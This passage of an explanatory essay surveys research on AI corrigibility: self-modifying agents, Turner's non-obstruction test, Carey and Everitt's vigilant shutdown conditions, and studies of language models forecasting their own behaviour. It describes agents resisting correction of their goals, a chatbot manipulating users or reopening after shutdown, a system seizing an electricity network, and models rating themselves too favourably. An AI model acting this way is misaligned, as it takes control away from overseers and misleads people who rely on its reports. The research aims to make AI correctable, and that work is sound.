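An agent's later policy may also depend on what it does to itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can choose at every step which policy or goal they will have at the next. (They don't count the learning in Q-learning or SARSA as self-modification, because a single fixed rule still determines how the agent responds to its whole history.)

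In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the highest score. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent will earn 0.1 per step if it keeps its goal, which is worth 1 in total. If it rewrites the goal, it will earn 0.1 for its present move, then stop caring about chess and earn nothing more.

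| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either one | 1 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 1 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it will then count everything that happens as a success. The ignorant agent makes a naive planner's mistake. It assumes that it will keep playing as it does now however it changes itself, so it sees no difference between the two options and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because, like a sophisticated planner, it predicts how it would play after the change and judges the result by its present goal.

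Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goal. The proof covers only situations that the agent will reach. A new policy might act badly in other situations, but this would not affect the outcome.

A realistic agent therefore loses nothing by being able to change itself. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it will also resist designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goal. It predicts that the corrected agent would do worse by the current goal, just as an agent that had stopped caring about chess would. So a realistic agent whose goal gives it no reason to enter the room will also have no reason to let anyone give it a goal that does.

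The proof also requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) generalises it to agents that can fall slightly short of the best available value, and shows that their losses may grow exponentially with time. This can happen partly because the agent discounts future value. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 accepts any choice within 0.1 of the best. If a change to itself will ruin everything from the 44th step onwards, the loss calculated today is at most 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, so the agent may accept the change. Calculated at the 44th step, the loss is up to 10. Agents that have slightly inaccurate knowledge but choose perfectly given what they believe do not deteriorate in this way. The paper claims only that the theory allows such deterioration, not that every imperfect agent will suffer it.

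### Forecasting what people could do

Designers care about the robot's options largely because of what people want, so they could instead score an act by its effect on people. In 2020, Turner proposed such a test, which he called non-obstruction. For each of a range of goals that a person might have, the test compares what she would achieve by pursuing that goal with the AI switched on and with it switched off. The AI is non-obstructive if switching it on doesn't leave her worse off for any of these goals.

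In Turner's example, a person can have doughnuts or dogs if she leaves the AI off. If she turns it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, doughnuts and dogs. An AI that always chooses pancakes helps a person who likes pancakes best and obstructs one who wants a dog. Any other fixed choice would obstruct someone too. The person knows what she wants even if the AI doesn't, so the AI can serve many possible goals by leaving her some control over the result.

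A robot that locks the room with a code only it knows would fail this test. With the robot off, entering the room is worth 0.9², or 0.81, to a person who wants to enter and is two moves away. If she has to ask the robot and wait two more steps, entering is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

Non-obstruction also avoids self-fulfilling forecasts because it uses a separate prediction of a person's conduct for each goal she might have. The test depends on what she would do if she wanted the room, so locking it is not harmless just because nobody wants it today.

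Joe Collman objected that people may pursue their goals badly, and that the test guarantees nothing if it assumes they are better at it than they are. Suppose someone would achieve a value of 6 without the AI, and the AI replaces her tools with a machine worth 10 if she operates it correctly and 0 if she doesn't. The AI passes if the test assumes she will operate it correctly. But if her chance of doing so is only 0.4, the machine is worth an expected 4 to her, and she is worse off.

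A realistic forecast causes a different problem. Collman imagines people who cannot yet tell whether they want P or Q. Their present plan is ideal for Q but only 40 per cent as good as it could be for P. The AI could tell them about another plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q and much better for P. Telling them would help, but it would leave them slightly worse off if they turned out to want Q, so the test forbids it. Turner suggested allowing a small loss, and Collman agreed that a margin of perhaps 2 per cent would handle the likely cases.

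Turner also replied that he meant non-obstruction to explain why people want to be able to correct AI systems, not to serve as a rule for choosing what an AI should do. If people pursue their goals badly, he argued, they will get bad results even from an AI that lets them correct it. This is a fair defence of the explanation. But anyone who wanted to turn the test into a score would need to forecast how people would act under every goal in the range, and Collman's examples show how much the score would depend on the forecast's accuracy.

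### An overseer who stops it in time

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) require less of the human, who only has to decide whether to ask an AI system to shut down. They call her vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, leaving the system on would be worse on average than shutting it down. They calculate the value of leaving it on from the policy the system will actually follow. A vigilant person therefore acts as if she had compared the predicted-use value of leaving the system on with the value of turning it off.

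Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user who wants to stop, or open a new window after she has told it to shut down. Suppose half the users value the conversation at 1, the other half value it at −1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the chatbot obeys and doesn't manipulate anyone, the users who dislike the conversation shut the chatbot down, and the average value is ½.

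Now suppose the conversation seriously harms the users who dislike it, with a value of −10, and each of them fails to ask for shutdown with probability *m*. The average result is then ½ − 5*m*, so if they fail more than one time in ten, it would have been better never to turn the chatbot on, even though the off switch works.

Carey and Everitt use a version of Turner's test in which a system is non-obstructive if it does at least as well for the person as shutting down would. They prove that a system obeys requests to shut down and ensures that she is vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in her values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. The requirement is strict because, for any possible lapse in vigilance, she could have values that make the lapse arbitrarily bad for her.

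Another of their examples shows why good results under a person's present values are not enough. A chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what would be good for her, then does the opposite of what she asks, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if she instead valued being obeyed, it would always fail her, so it is obstructive.

Even a vigilant overseer and an obedient system can leave people badly off. For instance, a system could take control of an electricity network, so that shutting it down would be even worse than letting it continue. A vigilant overseer would then have no reason to ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt therefore add a requirement, which they call caution, that shutting the system down must never leave people worse off on average than some neutral level. They prove that an obedient and cautious system with a vigilant overseer does people no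 harm on average.

These conditions are hard to meet. A person can be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, but then the system is of no use to her. To be vigilant with fewer requests, she needs to know more about what the system will do. Vigilance and caution also depend on what is truly good for her, and designers who could specify that could instead build a system to pursue it. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could help people stay vigilant by debating a plan's merits. To encourage caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and similar penalties. So even a criterion that relies on people's predicted conduct may need a best-use score to keep shutdown harmless.

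### Asking a language model what it will do

The simplest way to forecast what a language model will do is to ask it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well this works on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They compared each model's predictions with how often it did these things in different situations. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the larger ones both with and without reasoning.

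| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

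A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in a model's behaviour from one situation to another. The models did no worse when asked about AI agents in general, which suggests they relied on general knowledge of how AI systems behave rather than special knowledge of themselves. The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

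On average, other models' behaviour was the best guide to what a given model would do, but it is least useful where models differ most. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that almost none of the predictable variation in which school subjects are hard for a model is specific to that model. In one evaluation of how well agents keep to a policy, almost all of the predictable variation is model-specific, and the average behaviour of other models did not help with prediction. What an agent will do with an option left open to it may be more like the policy evaluation.

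The models also gave themselves more favourable rates than they gave AI agents in general, about 0.15 lower on behaviours where a high rate is harmful. An error of that size can reverse a decision about whether to keep an option open. Suppose that giving an agent access to a company's accounts is worth 2 if it uses them properly and −10 if it misuses them. Access is then worth 0.8 at a predicted misuse rate of 0.10, so the company should grant it, but −1 at a rate of 0.25.

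Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result on shorter tasks in *Me, Myself, and π*. Without reasoning first, models had to predict, for example, one of the first ten words of their own answer or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it over. They predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.021). But the models listed in the paper named the right word only 38 to 60 per cent of the time.

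Both findings can be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may already represent something about its next answer while it processes the question, whereas nothing in a single answer represents how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. The value of a preserved option usually depends on this longer-run behavior. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between prediction and action. For example, models can state that taking turns would solve a coordination game and then fail to take turns when they play it.

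Training may not close the gap. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models got better at the particular kind of prediction they had practised. But the training also changed their behaviour, so their new predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Designers who train an agent to report *q* accurately would therefore have to measure *q* again afterwards, with the door unlocked.
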